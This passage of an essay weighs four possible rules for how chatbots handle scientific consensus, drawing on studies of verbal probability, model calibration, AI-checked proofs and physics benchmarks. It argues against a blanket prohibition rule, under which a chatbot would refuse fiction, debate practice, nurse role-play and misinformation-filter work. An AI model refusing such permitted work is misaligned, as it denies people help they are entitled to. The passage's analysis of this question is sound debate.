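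Wording can also mislead people about how much scientists agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants took both "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean a chance of roughly 20%. But 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". In another experiment, people inferred more agreement from "10–33%" than from "unlikely". A chatbot that copied the IPCC's vocabulary could therefore make scientists seem divided when they are not. This is a reason to give numbers more readily than OpenAI's instructions to its models suggest.

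Confidence numbers help only if they are accurate. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a model states its confidence, it is generating more text. It has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right, and common ways of asking for its confidence produce overconfident answers. *Don't Think Twice!* (2025) tested models on climate statements that IPCC authors had labelled with confidence levels, and found that too much reasoning made the models' calibration worse. Newer models may do better, but an evidence rule needs some check on a model's stated confidence.

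### Arguing the other side on request

Suppose a debater, a novelist and a sceptical researcher each ask a chatbot for the best case that vaccines cause autism. An assertion rule allows the chatbot to help all three, as it does with the student's debate speech, because none of them has asked for the chatbot's own view.

A rule that requires an AI system to report the scientific consensus would still let it help a debater argue against that consensus or a novelist write a character who rejects it, as long as it included a sentence stating the consensus. The debater could use that sentence to prepare for rebuttals, but it would ruin the novel if the system made the character say it. A sensible rule would therefore apply to the system's conversation with the user and not to the fiction it writes.

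A prohibition rule makes the system refuse all three requests. Its supporters can fairly say that a campaigner could claim to be a novelist, delete the note about the consensus and print the rest as a leaflet. An AI system can produce thousands of persuasive versions at almost no cost. But the rule would stop a nurse from rehearsing a conversation with a worried parent, or a programmer from collecting examples to train a misinformation filter. Campaigners could still use an open model or copy one of the many existing leaflets.

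Sceptical researchers have the strongest claim to an AI system's help. The physicist Richard Muller took objections to the climate consensus seriously, rechecked the temperature records, and confirmed the consensus. A system that refused to write the best case against a consensus claim would make such tests harder.

Restricting invented evidence would be better than restricting arguments. A character in a novel can cite a study that doesn't exist because readers know the book is fiction, but a debate speech or a memo to a researcher should not, because its audience will assume the study is real. This rule would keep fabricated studies out of campaign leaflets, though it would not stop campaigners from choosing true but misleading facts.

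OpenAI is similarly permissive. It reserves the rules that nobody can override mainly for things like catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. It also expects businesses that restrict their users too heavily to lose those users to competitors. Competition would no longer protect users in this way if a state imposed the same prohibition on every chatbot.

### Proofs that need no vote

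A consensus rule assumes that experts know the answer before the AI system does, and in mathematics this is no longer always true. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists several important problems that AI agents have solved. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down after a finite time. This settled one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Another result concerns the "dying percolation conjecture" about a grid whose links are open at random. An infinite connected cluster appears once the share of open links passes a critical value, and the conjecture is that none exists exactly at that value.

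Both results have formal versions that a computer can check. The percolation proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author states the theorem and writes out every step in Lean, which accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof.

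A chatbot should therefore say such a theorem is true as soon as the check succeeds, even if only a few mathematicians have read the proof. Requiring it to wait for a survey would delay a correct answer without making it more reliable.

The same approach works for some calculations in physics. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems that a world expert could typically solve in about a day. GPT-6 Astra, without human hints but with web access, solved 49 of them for under $3 each on average. The physicists rechecked several other answers that had first looked wrong and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every such case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of other physics tests, also found apparent model errors that were really errors in the problem, the reference solution or the marking.

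These physicists changed their answers because they reworked the problems and found the mistakes, not because a model gave different ones. They were correcting solutions that individual contributors had supplied, which is very different from overturning the settled view of a field.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a growth in a rat's liver is a tumour. The Navier–Stokes result also doesn't show that water ever behaves this way, because the equations treat water as continuous, while real water consists of molecules. The one problem that Astra failed required working backwards from a curve to an equation that could have produced it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to inferring the underlying physics from slightly imprecise data. Empirical scientists face that kind of problem all the time, although one failure proves little.

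### When should a system back its own analysis?

Suppose an AI system checks 10,000 empirical claims that experts accept, and 200 of them (2%) are false. If the system detects 80% of the false claims, it will correctly object to 160. If it also mistakenly objects to 5% of the 9,800 true claims, it will wrongly object to 490. Only about a quarter of its objections will then be sound, so a user should usually side with the experts when the system disagrees with them. If it mistakenly objects to only 0.1% of the true claims, about 94% of its objections will be sound. If it mistakenly objects to about 1.6% of them, half of its objections will be sound.

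The system's rate of mistaken objections therefore matters as much as the number of errors it finds. Without web access, Astra wrongly called two of the 50 physics problems impossible to solve. Rejecting a problem differs from rejecting a consensus, but a 4% rate of mistaken objections would be too high in this example.

The system's analysis deserves more weight when someone can check it without trusting the system. People can easily confirm a specific objection, such as a coding error in a published study or patients counted twice, but not a general impression that the literature is weak. The analysis should also count for more if the system has evidence that the experts had not seen or a measured record on similar questions.

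*AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta et al., 2026) suggests a good standard for how a system should disagree. Under this standard, AI systems should produce results that fit established knowledge or openly flag the conflict, with reasoning that scientists can trace and check. A system could say: "Most specialists accept this result, but I think it is probably wrong because the analysis counted some patients twice. I may have misread the records, and rerunning the analysis would settle it." The user then learns what the experts think, why the system disagrees and how to find out who is right.

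The system also needs to separate what it believes from what it recommends. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued, against Rudner, that deciding how to act requires value judgements in a way that deciding what to believe does not. A system might think that a standard cancer treatment is probably less effective than doctors believe and still advise a patient not to stop taking it. Stopping could be fatal if the system is wrong, whereas asking researchers to re-examine the treatment carries little risk.

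### Could AI slow the correction of mistakes?

If AI systems mostly repeat what experts now think, they could make a mistaken consensus last longer. A young researcher with an unusual idea might ask a chatbot about it, hear that the field has rejected it, and give up on the idea. A journal reviewer might ask the same chatbot and get the same answer. Their judgements would appear independent, although both had consulted the same source. The papers they then wrote would also become training text for later models.

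There is some evidence of the tendencies this would require. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that stronger models usually apply the right physics but sometimes use a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question requires. In the tests by Chandra and colleagues, two weaker systems copied five-dimensional formulas from a published paper for a four-dimensional problem. Thais and colleagues cite research showing that AI adoption has narrowed scientific fields towards problems where AI makes measurable progress.

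None of this shows that AI has yet kept people believing a false theory. The physicists' errors suggest that AI could instead help correct accepted mistakes, since a model that can check work cheaply and without tiring may find errors that nobody had time to look for. But GPT-6 Astra wasn't given the physicists' answers when it solved those problems, so we don't know whether it would have challenged them. Researchers could test this by giving a model an accepted but faulty solution and measuring how often it finds the fault.

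Human experts can get stuck in the same way. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that new estimates can stay too close to old ones. They suggested that authors write down their own views before any discussion. Developers could similarly have a model analyse the data before it sees the accepted answer, then have it explain any difference.

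Requiring AI systems to follow an official source between its updates would slow correction further. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of its next physical-science report from August to October 2026, five years after the last one came out.

### Five requests under the four rules

The table shows how each rule works as written if developers do no more than it requires. The dioxin question dates from 2000, when Douglas described toxicologists as divided.

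| Request | Reporting rule | Assertion rule | Prohibition rule | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is causing global warming? | Says that climate scientists agree it is mainly humans | Says it is mainly humans | May not blame the sun, but may decline to answer | Says it is mainly humans and explains how researchers know |
| What is the best carbon policy? | Reports any agreed findings about costs and emissions | Gives those findings as its own, then may favour any policy | May favour any policy if it does not deny those findings | Estimates what each policy would do and says which values would favour it |
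| Do vaccines cause autism? | Says that researchers overwhelmingly agree they do not | Says no | May not say yes | Says almost certainly not, with most confidence about the measles vaccine |
| Does dioxin have a safe dose? (2000) | Has no consensus to report | May say yes or no | May say yes or no | Explains both views and gives an uncertain estimate |
| Recheck an accepted result that turns out to be wrong | Gives its finding and adds that most experts accept the old result | Has to endorse the old result | Has to withhold its finding | Gives its finding, its confidence and its reasons |

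Carbon policy shows how little any consensus rule can do when a question involves values. The Breakthrough Institute's *What The Science Can’t Say About Climate Change* argues that "science says" may work for a limited range of basic questions but not for most of the complex decisions societies face. Most economists agree that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy standards for cars, and a chatbot should say so, but that does not settle whether the tax is fair. An evidence rule can separate the question of cost from the question of fairness, although a chatbot would also have to say that current models are bad at predicting how policies work in combination.

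A reporting rule requires a statement about what experts believe, which stays true even when the experts are wrong. In 1980, a chatbot that said "doctors agree that acid causes ulcers" would have been accurate. The rule is also easy to check, and it leaves the system free to disagree. But it doesn't address whether a consensus deserves trust, and a developer could comply while undermining the consensus, as critics say Grokipedia does.

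The case for an assertion rule is that many people want a plain answer and cannot weigh the studies themselves. Models also still judge evidence unreliably, so on settled questions a model may be right more often by deferring to experts than by relying on its own judgement. The rule fails worst in the last row of the table, where the system has found an error but must still endorse the old result. A researcher could not trust such a system, because its agreement with the consensus might reflect the data or just the rule.

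Of the four rules, only a prohibition would directly limit the mass production of persuasive falsehoods. It is easiest to defend for a few medical claims that could quickly kill someone who believed them. As a general rule, it is too broad, because it would block fiction, debate practice and scientific correction, and too weak, because a system could comply by refusing to discuss vaccines at all.

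Only the evidence rule gives useful guidance for all five requests. It lets a system be firm about warming, uncertain about dioxin and open about an error it has found. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a developer who distrusts mainstream science can claim to be following the evidence. Outsiders could check the system's calibration, but many scientific questions take decades to settle. It would be faster to compare the system's confidence with that of IPCC authors, as *Don't Think Twice!* did. But a system would then score lower for disagreeing with the experts even when it was right, and developers who trained for that test would end up with something close to an assertion rule.
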